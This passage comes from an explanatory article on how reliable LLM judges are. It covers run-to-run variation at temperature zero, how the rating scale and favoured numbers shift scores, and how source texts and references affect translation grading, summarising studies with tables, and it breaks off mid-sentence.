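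In those experiments, Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed older answer. The share of verdicts that differed between two runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the true rates could be higher. The judges also scored MT-Bench answers individually, from 1 to 10. These scores show which of any two models did better on a question, or whether they tied. Counting only the first part of each question, that result changed between two runs in 5.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and in 14.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

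Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who ran judges locally and found no variation at temperature zero but substantial variation at higher temperatures. This fits the idea that shared servers cause the variation that hosted models still show at temperature zero, although the local and hosted studies used different models and tasks.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they should change a token only when the two most likely candidates have almost the same probability. If a 7 has a probability of 50% and a 6 has 30%, no plausible rounding error will reverse them. If the probabilities are 40.01% and 39.99%, one easily could. Most items should therefore never change, and a few should change often. Two tests roughly fit this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 12% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons ever changed in ten runs, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40%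 of the time. In Yorke's test, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with a clear winner. Random sampling would also affect close calls most, so the pattern does not prove that rounding is the cause.

### Does temperature zero solve the problem?

Many users set the temperature to zero and assume that this solves the problem. They reason that scores vary because the software picks tokens at random. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so they expect the same prompt to always get the same score. They also assume that people can rely on a score that never changes.

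Random sampling causes much of the variation. In Lau's study, the spread of Gemini's scores dropped to about zero at temperature zero, and the two GPT models also became clearly steadier. The spread hardly changed for the Claude models, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature zero than at temperature 1. Average scores stayed broadly the same.

Yagubyan found similarly mixed results when the judges picked the better of two answers. At temperature 1, the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, but the explanation may be simpler: the order of the two answers changed at random between runs, so the prompts were not identical. A judge that always picks the first answer would change its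 verdict about half the time, even if its output for each exact prompt never varied. One task did have a rate of 50% at temperature zero.

A model run on one's own machine with a fixed batch size usually gives an identical prompt an identical score. Ayyagari's and Yorke's results show that this is not a safe assumption for a hosted model. Consistency also doesn't seem to be a stable property of a particular model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's main test, with 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts changing, but in Lau's test it was one of the judges that temperature zero did not help.

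Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Lau asked for decimal scores on three qualities with written reasoning for each, whereas Ayyagari asked for a choice between answers. Ayyagari's main test also compared each answer with one by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which probably produced few close calls. In a pilot that compared two more similar models, Haiku changed 2.9% of its verdicts, about twenty times the rate in the main test. The pilot also used a freer reply format and different prompts, so the closeness of the answers may not fully explain the increase. To find out how consistent a judge is, a user needs to test it with the actual prompt on items like those it will grade.

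Another common worry with hosted judges is that the provider may change the model version. Yorke repeated a May test of GPT-4.1 in August using an undated model name, which lets the provider update the model. The outcome changed for about 19% of prompts, no more than in same-day reruns of a fixed version, so ordinary variation between runs could account for all the changes over the three months.

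A fixed score is not necessarily more dependable. Setting the temperature to zero selects the most probable score but does not make the underlying distribution any narrower. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives an essay a 7 with probability 0.4, a 5 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.3. The expected score is 5.5, and the judge is more likely to give a 4 or a 5 than a 7. At temperature zero, ten runs would all produce a 7, which could convince a user that the judge was certain. Ten runs at temperature 1 would reveal the disagreement and give an average near 5.5.

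A judge can give consistent scores that are wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position and the third-lowest agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

Lau argues that a consistent score is valuable even when it is wrong. If a judge always gives a bad answer a 1, users can learn to disregard that score, but if it alternates between 0 and 1, they do not know which score to trust. This is fair for items that somebody has checked by hand, but among the thousands that nobody checks, a wrong score that never changes is harder to notice than one that does. Temperature zero is still useful for reproducing a result or finding a bug because it removes one source of differences between runs, but it does not show how close the judge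 was to giving another score.

### Does switching off sampling make a judge less accurate?

Haldar and Hockenmaier raise a different objection to temperature zero. They argue that switching off sampling makes scores steadier but reduces agreement with human labels, as it did for their judges on SummaC. They measured agreement by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Guessing would score 50%.

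| Judge | One sampled run, on average | Standard deviation between runs | No sampling | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 2.06 points | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% | 0.50 points | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 0.32 points | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The losses are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points. None is larger than the standard deviation between single sampled runs, so each unsampled result is about as good as an ordinary sampled one. All three judges did worse without sampling, but that would happen one time in eight even if sampling made no difference. The figures are consistent with either a small effect or none.

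Combining three runs has a much clearer benefit. A majority vote beat the average single run by 2.3 points for Llama, 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for Qwen3. Voting helps only if the runs differ, so a user who switches off sampling gives up this gain. The gain is a better reason to keep sampling than the drop of a few tenths of a point, but it applies only to people willing to pay for several runs.

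The size of the gain also shows how much of a judge's error is random. If Qwen3's mistakes were independent from run to run, and one treats the figures as ordinary accuracy, the chance that at least two of three runs are right would be

0.794³ + 3 × 0.794² × 0.206 ≈ 0.89

The majority vote would then reach 89%, but it reached 80.6%. Most of Qwen3's mistakes must therefore recur on the same summaries, where repeated runs cannot correct them. The same calculation for Llama predicts a rise from 59.1% to 63.5%, and the vote reached 61.4%. Llama got about half of the predicted gain and Qwen3 about an eighth, which fits Llama's much lower agreement between runs.

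The benefit of sampling may also depend on whether the judge gives its score before or after its reasoning. Stureborg and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-3.5 on SummEval and averaged ten replies at each setting. When the score came first, agreement with the experts fell steadily as the temperature rose. When the reasoning came first, agreement improved sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5, then levelled off or declined. They suggest that a higher temperature produces more varied explanations, and that averaging the scores partly cancels their errors. Still, a single score-first reply at temperature zero agreed with the experts more closely than the best average of ten reasoning-first replies.

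## How the choice of rating scale changes the score

A new rating scale means a new prompt, and so possibly a new score distribution. To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually convert them to a range of 0 to 100:

converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Converting a judge's score to another scale by formula may not give the score the judge would produce if prompted with that scale. Rescaled to 0–100, a 4 on a 0–5 scale becomes 80, and a 7 on a 1–10 scale becomes 100 × 6 / 9, or about 67. A judge picks a score token by its probability in context, rather than first determining a level of quality and then finding the matching point on the scale. A "4" after a prompt that mentions 0–5 and an "80" after a prompt that mentions 0–100 are different tokens in different contexts, so a high probability for one doesn't guarantee a high probability for the other.

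Rounding adds a smaller error, which can reach 10 points out of 100 when a judge uses whole numbers on a 0–5 scale. For example, a judge that would give a text 70 out of 100 has to choose between 3 and 4, which convert to 60 and 80.

### One judge on thirteen scales

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change when only the range of the scale changes. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, then graded its own answers on thirteen scales. The benchmarks cover maths (MATH-500 and AIME), science (GPQA Main), programming (LiveCodeBench), difficult user requests (Arena-Hard) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). The grading prompt asked for a single number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality. It gave the minimum and maximum but did not explain what any score meant.

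The study uses scores on the 0–5 scale as its baseline and counts how many converted scores differ from them by more than 10 or 20 points. The first two numeric columns below pool these counts over all six benchmarks.

| Scale | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points | Average score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | baseline | baseline | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 93.3 |
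| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 4.4% | 94.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 93.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 6.2% | 98.0 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 94.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 94.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 6.9% | 94.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% | 89.9 |

Across the twelve other scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Several of those scales have ranges that hardly anyone would use. On the four familiar scales (0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1000), about 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

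The 10-point cut-off also exaggerates some differences between scales. A 9 on the 0–10 scale converts to 90, exactly 10 points below full marks, so it does not count as a move. A 1.4 on the 0.74–1.48 scale converts to 89.2 and does count as a move, although it is only 0.8 points lower.

In a separate test, GPT-5-mini graded eight models' answers on six of the scales. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points but did not change the models' ranking.

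### How a 7.0 became an 80

Kim and colleagues then tried more ranges to find out what makes a scale unstable. The clearest case is a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The judge wrote 7.0 for 58.5% of the answers, which converts to

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80

On the 0–5 scale, the model gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum score, which converts to 100. On a 6–7 scale, it gave 77.9% of the same answers a 7.0, which also converts to 100. On a 6.2–7.2 scale, which is equally wide, 7.0 was again the most common score, but it converts to 80.

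Scores on these extra ranges were compared with a 0–100 baseline instead of a 0–5 one. On average over the six benchmarks, 81.5% of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on the 6–7 scale. On the 3.7–4.7 scale, 59.2% moved by that much, and the most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90 on the 0–100 scale.

An unusual maximum does not always move many scores. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often wrote 2.0, which converts to about 95 out of 100, and only 12.1% of scores moved by more than 10 points. The width of the scale also matters, because a difference of 0.1 is worth 10 points on a scale one point wide but only 1 point on a 0–10 scale. When the scale started at 0.74, raising the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74 reduced the share of scores that moved that far from 16.0% to 9.6%.

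Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge favors certain numbers and doesn't fully adapt them to the range. This fits the scores of 7.0 well, but it doesn't explain why the most common score on a scale from 3.33 to 4.07 was 4.07 rather than 4.0. They acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear.

### How much of this is ordinary variation?

The judge ran at temperature zero, but hosted models can still give different scores for identical prompts. Kim and colleagues do not report a second run on the same scale, so some of the scores that changed might have changed even without a new scale. If the judge uses whole numbers on the 0–5 scale, a one-point change between runs would count as a 20-point change on a 100-point scale.

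The results limit how much ordinary variation can explain. The 10% or so that moved on the familiar scales already includes any such variation. If the judge is about equally noisy on every scale, noise cannot account for all of the 24.0% on the 0.74–1.48 scale, let alone the gap between 16.0% and 81.5%. Noise could account for much of the movement between 0–5 and 0–10.

Lee and colleagues provide the missing comparison for older judges. They measured Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on one scale, and between scores on different scales. These are their results for rating how harmless a chatbot's replies are:

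| Judge | Temperature | Two or more runs on 1–5 | Two or more runs on 1–10 | 1–5 against 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.678 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.688 |

Changing the scale hardly reduced GPT-4 Turbo's agreement below its normal level. At temperature 0.1, Llama repeated its scores almost perfectly on each scale, but agreement between the scales was only 0.688, so most of that disagreement must come from the scale. At temperature 1, Llama's agreement between scales was about the same as between its runs on the 1–5 scale, which makes the scale's effect hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

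Replacing numbers with words had a larger effect. GPT-4 Turbo's alpha fell to 0.908 when the 1–5 scale was compared with five labels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and to 0.788 when the 1–10 scale was compared with a yes-or-no answer. Llama's alpha between the 1–5 scale and the five labels was at most 0.254.

### Differences between tasks, languages and judges

Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks of everyday requests and writing, then divided all eight into tasks with checkable answers and tasks that call for more judgement. On average, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the checkable tasks and 19.9% on the others. The division is rough, since scores moved more often on AIME's maths problems (14.6%) than on Arena-Hard's open-ended requests (9.9%), perhaps because nearly all the Arena-Hard answers got close to full marks.

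Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six judges on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if a judge's scores, once converted to a common range, are identical on all three scales. The correlation averaged 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. For the smallest judge, Mistral 7B, it was 0.479 on MT-Bench. The judges ran at temperature 1, so these figures also reflect random variation between runs.

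The language of the grading prompt mattered mainly on unusual scales. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same English answers with prompts in four languages. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points with an English prompt, 31.8% with a Japanese one, 53.8% with a Korean one and 63.8% with a Chinese one. Between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, 6% to 7% of scores moved that much in all four languages. IFEval scores were more sensitive to the change from 0–5 to 0–10, and the share that moved by more than 10 points rose from 20.0% with an English prompt to 27.9% with a Korean one.

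Seventeen judges also graded GPT-5-mini's answers to AIME and GPQA Main on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. These questions have known answers, so the study could measure how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 12.7% |
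| GPT-5-mini | 91.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 99.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that stronger and larger judges are generally less affected by a change of scale, but there are substantial exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B was better than Qwen3 8B at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet six times as many of its scores changed with the scale. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest judge was the steadiest. The comparison used only one very unusual range, so it does not show that Llama would do as badly when the scale changes from 0–5 to 0–10.

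### Telling the judge when to award the maximum

If a judge stops at 7.0 on a scale that ends at 7.2, one remedy is to tell it when to give 7.2. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and intermediate values to partially correct ones. They also tried listing every allowed score (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) without explaining when to use each. The table gives the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale.

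| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of allowed scores | Instruction about the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA Main | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the problem on MATH-500, where the judge gave the maximum to 95.4% of answers, but on Arena-Hard only 24.2% received it. This is probably because a maths answer can be plainly correct, whereas a judge can nearly always find something to improve in an open-ended reply. The word "perfect" may have made the judge stricter than on the 0–5 scale, where the prompt had no such instruction.

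The experiment measures agreement between two scales, so it does not show that the new scores were more accurate. It also covers only three unusual ranges. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, where the original problem was smaller, the instruction only reduced the IFEval share from 36.4% to 30.6%. Most users can avoid the problem more easily by choosing a scale with a round maximum.

### Favoured numbers

Judges also give some numbers much more often than others on ordinary scales. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a 1–100 scale. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than scores such as 92, and there were smaller peaks at other multiples of 5. The judges almost never gave scores from 1 to 60. In practice, they therefore used far fewer than 100 distinct scores.

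A judge's preference for certain numbers can change how it ranks texts as well as the scores it gives them. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) compares four versions of a five-point scale, numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. If a judge added one to every score when the scale shifted up by one, its rank correlation with human ratings would stay the same. But when Qwen2.5 14B rated the coherence of SummEval summaries, the correlation was 0.468 on the 1–5 scale and 0.313 on the 2–6 scale. The judges always picked the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the drop.

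On the 2–6 scale, the smaller Llama models mostly gave 4s, while the smaller Qwen models mostly gave 2s. Llama 3.1 8B did best on the 3–7 scale, so the usual 1–5 scale is not always the best choice. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that relabelling the scores in a rubric can also change the scores a model gives.

Researchers have tested two explanations for these preferences. The first is that they come from alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after this training. The models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. After alignment, scores often clustered around 8, even for sets of translations whose human ratings were distributed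 quite differently.

Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high when most scores sit close to one value with a few far away. For English–German translations, it rose from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.41 to 53 for Mistral. It rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar corrections, but in only 15 of 28 for translation.

The comparison is also confounded, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions may spread its scores widely when it is partly guessing. Sato and colleagues raise this possibility, and the aligned models did usually agree better with people. The evidence supports a link between alignment and favoured scores, but does not show which part of the training is responsible.

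The other explanation is that models output some numbers more often than others, whatever the task. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five models for random numbers within a rating scale's range, then used the results to correct the models' scores. On a 1–5 scale, an unbiased model would output each number 20% of the time. If a model outputs a 5 in 40% of its random picks, the correction at full strength halves the probability that it gives a score of 5, then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 1.

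The correction worked best when the request for a random number came after the instructions for the grading task. The average rank correlation with human ratings then rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries, from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity, and from 0.563 to 0.617 for sentence relatedness. Much of the gain on similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 0.075 to 0.470, while Qwen and Mistral barely changed.

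On the fourth task, which was to rate an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, the correction made little difference. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3, but they did not favour 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A general preference for certain numbers seems to explain some of the favoured scores, but not the 3s on this task.

Other explanations remain conjecture. Stureborg and colleagues note that people also favour round numbers and that school marks seldom fall below 60, which suggests that models may have picked up both patterns from human writing. They leave the question open, and it cannot be settled from the score counts alone. Fujinuma tested shifted scales because language models can struggle with simple arithmetic, but did not test whether weak arithmetic causes the shifts in scores.

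### Why studies recommend different scales

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues recommended a 1–10 scale. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that 0–5 was best and 0–10 worst. The two studies used different models, measured different things, and treated ties differently.

Stureborg and colleagues wanted finer scales mainly to avoid ties. Suppose that a judge would give three summaries 71, 78 and 84 out of 100. In whole numbers on a 0–5 scale, all three get a 4, so the scores say nothing about their order. On a 0–10 scale they get 7, 8 and 8, which at least separates the weakest. For GPT-4 on SummEval, the Kendall correlations with expert ratings were as follows:

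| Scale | One reply at temperature 0 | Average of ten replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The 1–10 scale was clearly best for single replies, but the 1–5 scale did slightly better when scores were averaged over several replies, which leaves few ties on any scale. Allowing thirds of a point on the 1–5 scale (1, 1.33, 1.67 and so on) also raised its single-reply correlation to 0.413. Both results suggest that the main weakness of the 1–5 scale was how few scores it allowed.

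Research on search engines fits this explanation. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how relevant documents were to a query, then sorted the documents by score. They assessed the top ten results with a measure that is 1 for a perfect order. The average over ten datasets rose from 0.527 with two possible scores to 0.568 with five and 0.574 with seven, then levelled off at 0.571 with eleven. On one dataset, Touché, the measure fell steadily as the rating scale became finer.

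Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, which removes most of the disadvantage of 0–5. They measured how close the human and judge scores were, as well as whether the scores put the items in the same order. The intraclass correlation between average human and average judge scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike a Kendall correlation, this measure drops when judges are more lenient than humans, so the scale that gives the best order may not give the closest scores.

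The advantage of 0–5 is also small. The average gap between human and judge scores was 11.1% of the scale's length on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10. Li and colleagues repeated the test at four temperatures with two judges and concluded that the order of the scales was relatively stable. But Gemini's correlation on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst scales in the main result. At temperature 1, Gemini did slightly better on 0–100 than on 0–5.

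The weak result for 0–10 may partly reflect the human ratings. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), whereas the six women agreed almost equally well on both. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales. With a different group of human raters, a different scale might therefore have come out best.

The best scale also varies with the task and the judge. Li and colleagues found that judges agreed most closely with people on a 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on a 0–100 scale for rating how similar two sentences are. For rating grammar corrections, Sato and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B correlated best with people on a 1–5 scale (0.25, against 0.18 on both 0–9 and 1–100), while Qwen2 7B correlated best on 0–9 (0.37, against 0.35 on 1–5 and 0.30 on 1–100). They recommend choosing the range by testing it on items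 that people have already rated.

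## What the source text and a reference answer change

Besides the scale, a grading prompt may contain a source, a reference or both. Machine translation is convenient for studying their effect because researchers can remove either one and leave the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" (we don't speak Italian), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A judge that has only the English sentence can recognize that it is good English but can't detect that it names the wrong language. If the prompt includes the source, the judge can find the mistake by comparing the Italian with the English. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two English sentences, but it may then take points off a good translation that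 differs from the reference.

### Four versions of one translation prompt

Huang and colleagues tested their four prompts on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models scored translations in three language pairs from WMT's 2022 evaluation. The human scores came from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark every error and a formula deducts points for each, typically 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

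The table gives GPT-3.5's results. The first column of figures shows the share of pairs of translation systems that it ranked in the same order as the human scores. The other columns show Kendall correlations for single translations.

| Shown with the translation | System pairs in the right order | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.9% | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.195 |
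| Source | 87.6% | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| Reference | 89.1% | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Both | 87.6% | 0.255 | 0.274 | 0.211 |

Adding either the source or a reference made the ranking of systems much more accurate. But when the source was added to a prompt that already had a reference, all four figures fell slightly. The reference-only prompt's lead was statistically significant for single translations in all three language pairs, but not for the ranking of systems.

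The credit that the source deserves depends on what else is in the prompt. It raised the accuracy of the system ranking by 0.117 when added to the translation alone, and lowered it by 0.015 when added to a translation and a reference. Huang and colleagues combined the two effects with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With only two players, it is the average of what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

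source: [(0.876 − 0.759) + (0.876 − 0.891)] / 2 = 0.051

reference: [(0.891 − 0.759) + (0.876 − 0.876)] / 2 = 0.066

The two values add up to 0.117, the total gain from including both. The source's value is almost as large as the reference's, which is misleading for anyone who already has a reference, because adding the source to the reference gave a gain of −0.015. For single translations, the source's value was close to zero in all three language pairs (−0.010 to 0.001), and the reference's was between 0.025 and 0.073. For ranking systems, the source's value was negative with the smaller Llama models and Mistral, and the reference's was positive with all five judges.

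GPT-3.5 ranked 75.9% of system pairs correctly without seeing the source text or a reference translation. Huang and colleagues suspect that it scored the translations on fluency, which could work because systems that write more fluently also tend to translate better. As a check, they ranked systems using the probability that a model assigns to the words of a translation instead of the judges' scores. With no source or reference in the prompt, this alone put 65% to 71% of system pairs in the right order.

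They conclude that the judges could not make full use of their ability to compare languages. In a separate test that supports this, Huang and colleagues gave models the English source and 50 German translations with serious errors, such as a wrong number or name, and asked them to mark the errors. GPT-3.5 marked the whole error in 55% of cases and Llama 2 70B in 75%, but both also marked a lot of correct text. Training Llama 2 7B on human error annotations made it a better judge, but it still scored single translations best when given only a reference.

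The prompt's wording could also explain part of the result. When the prompt contained both texts, it instructed the judge to score the translation "with respect to the human reference" and gave no instruction about the source, so the judge had little reason to use the source. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may not hold for every prompt.

### Eight templates and six open models

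Qian and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the source. They used eight language pairs, including some with little training data, such as Nepali–English and Sinhala–English. Human raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100. The judges were six open models, and the best was OpenChat 3.5, one of the smallest. Averaged over the eight language pairs, its Spearman correlations with the human ratings were as follows:

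| Shown with the translation | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.39 |
| Reference | 0.42 |
| Source and error words | 0.46 |
| Source and reference | 0.53 |
| Source, reference and guidelines | 0.53 |

The results for the other models were mostly similar. Adding the source to a reference raised the correlation in 43 of the 48 combinations of six judges and eight language pairs. Adding a reference to the source also raised it in 43. Most of the exceptions came from Gemma 7B, whose correlation for Romanian–English was 0.62 with the source alone and 0.44 with both.

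The error words were words in the translation that human annotators had marked as wrong. Including them in the prompt helped OpenChat when there was no reference, but slightly lowered its average, to about 0.51, when there was one. Perhaps a judge that can compare a translation with a correct version gains little more from a list of the translation's mistakes.

The guidelines listed accuracy, context, grammar, syntax and readability for the judge to consider. With them, OpenChat's correlation was higher than with the plain source-and-reference prompt in three language pairs and lower in five. The two remaining templates, one requiring reasoning first and the other containing five scored examples, lowered its correlation in every pair.

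### Replies with no score

Some of the models often failed to give a score at all. Llama 2 13B was the worst case. For 891 English–German translations, the number of replies without a usable score was:

| Shown with the translation | Replies without a score |
|---|---|
| Source | 535 (60%) |
| Reference | 83 (9%) |
| Source and reference | 118 (13%) |
| Source and error words | 10 (1%) |
| Source, reference and error words | 8 (1%) |
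| Source, reference and guidelines | 123 (14%) |

Qian and colleagues left these items out of the correlations and reported their number separately as a measure of robustness. Llama's correlation of −0.006 when given the source alone is therefore based on only 356 translations, while its correlation of 0.072 when given error words is based on 881. Because the sets of items differ, the two figures alone do not show that error words made the scoring more accurate.

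If the missing items are a random sample, leaving them out only makes the correlation less precise. With a true correlation near zero, the standard error is about 0.034 for 891 items and 0.053 for 356. But a judge may fail more often on certain kinds of text, which can bias the correlation. Suppose people rank five translations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge forced to score all of them would rank them 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4. The Spearman correlation is 0.7. If the judge gives no score for the third translation, its order for the other four matches people's order, and the reported correlation is 1.

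Missing scores can also make a judge look worse. A judge that ranks the five translations 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 0.9. If the scores for the first and last, which were easy to place, are missing, the correlation drops to 0.5. A fair comparison of two prompts uses only the items scored under both and reports how many scores are missing under each.

OpenChat left out at most 25 scores for any language pair and template, so this problem hardly affects its results. The problem also occurs with newer models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) had four newer judges mark errors in a fixed format and used software to restrict their output to that format. Even so, the study excluded between 1.1% and 7.3% of the texts in each dataset because at least one judge returned an unusable reply. It excluded those texts for every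 judge, which keeps the comparison between judges fair but leaves open how they would have done on those texts.

### Why the two studies disagree about the source

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on English–German. Adding the source to a reference lowered the 7B model's Kendall correlation from 0.217 to 0.187 in Huang and colleagues' study, but raised its Spearman correlation from 0.040 to 0.088 in Qian and colleagues' study. Qian and colleagues' correlations are so low that the rise could be chance, but the large gap between the two studies' correlations suggests that the data or the prompts differed in some important way.

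The studies compared the judges with different kinds of human scores. An MQM score is a sum of deductions for marked errors, whereas Qian's raters gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. A judge that scores on general impressions might agree better with the overall scores. Huang's main figure also concerns the ranking of whole systems, which Qian and colleagues did not test and which can't be inferred from correlations for single translations.

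The references also differed. Qian's were post-edited, meaning that people made them by correcting machine output. Post-editing does not easily explain why the source helped in that study, where OpenChat did only slightly better with the reference than with the source, and best with both. If each reference is a corrected copy of the translation being judged, any difference between the two points to an error, so the reference should be unusually informative and leave little for the source to add. Post-editing could explain the result if weak judges rate two nearly identical sentences as equally good unless the source shows that a one-word difference matters, but neither study tested this.

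The language pair may matter too. Adding the source to the reference raised OpenChat's correlation by 0.18 for Sinhala–English but only by 0.06 for English–German, the only pair the studies share. Settling the question would require running the same judges on the same translations with both kinds of reference and both kinds of human rating.

### Newer judges

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models that reason at length before they answer. The models listed the errors in each translation, and a fixed formula turned each list into a score. The table shows how well these scores agreed with expert MQM scores on WMT's 2024 data, averaged over three language pairs and over rankings of systems and of single translations.

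| Judge | Source | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.8% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 54.9% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

The large models did best with the source alone and the small ones with the reference alone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that earlier models were too weak to compare a sentence with its translation, but that stronger models can. They also point out that MQM annotators work from the source without a reference, so a judge that does the same is closer to the human procedure.

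The figures for the small models come entirely from the ranking of systems. On single translations, both models averaged 51.5% with each of the three inputs. The larger models' results are more informative because the source gave better results on single translations too.

Zhan and colleagues also report Shapley values, in which the reference harms the large judges. These values do not mean what they did in the earlier study. Zhan and colleagues had no prompt with the translation alone, so when they calculated the source's value, they used the reference-only result in its place. If they treated the reference in the same way, its value for DeepSeek-R1 would be

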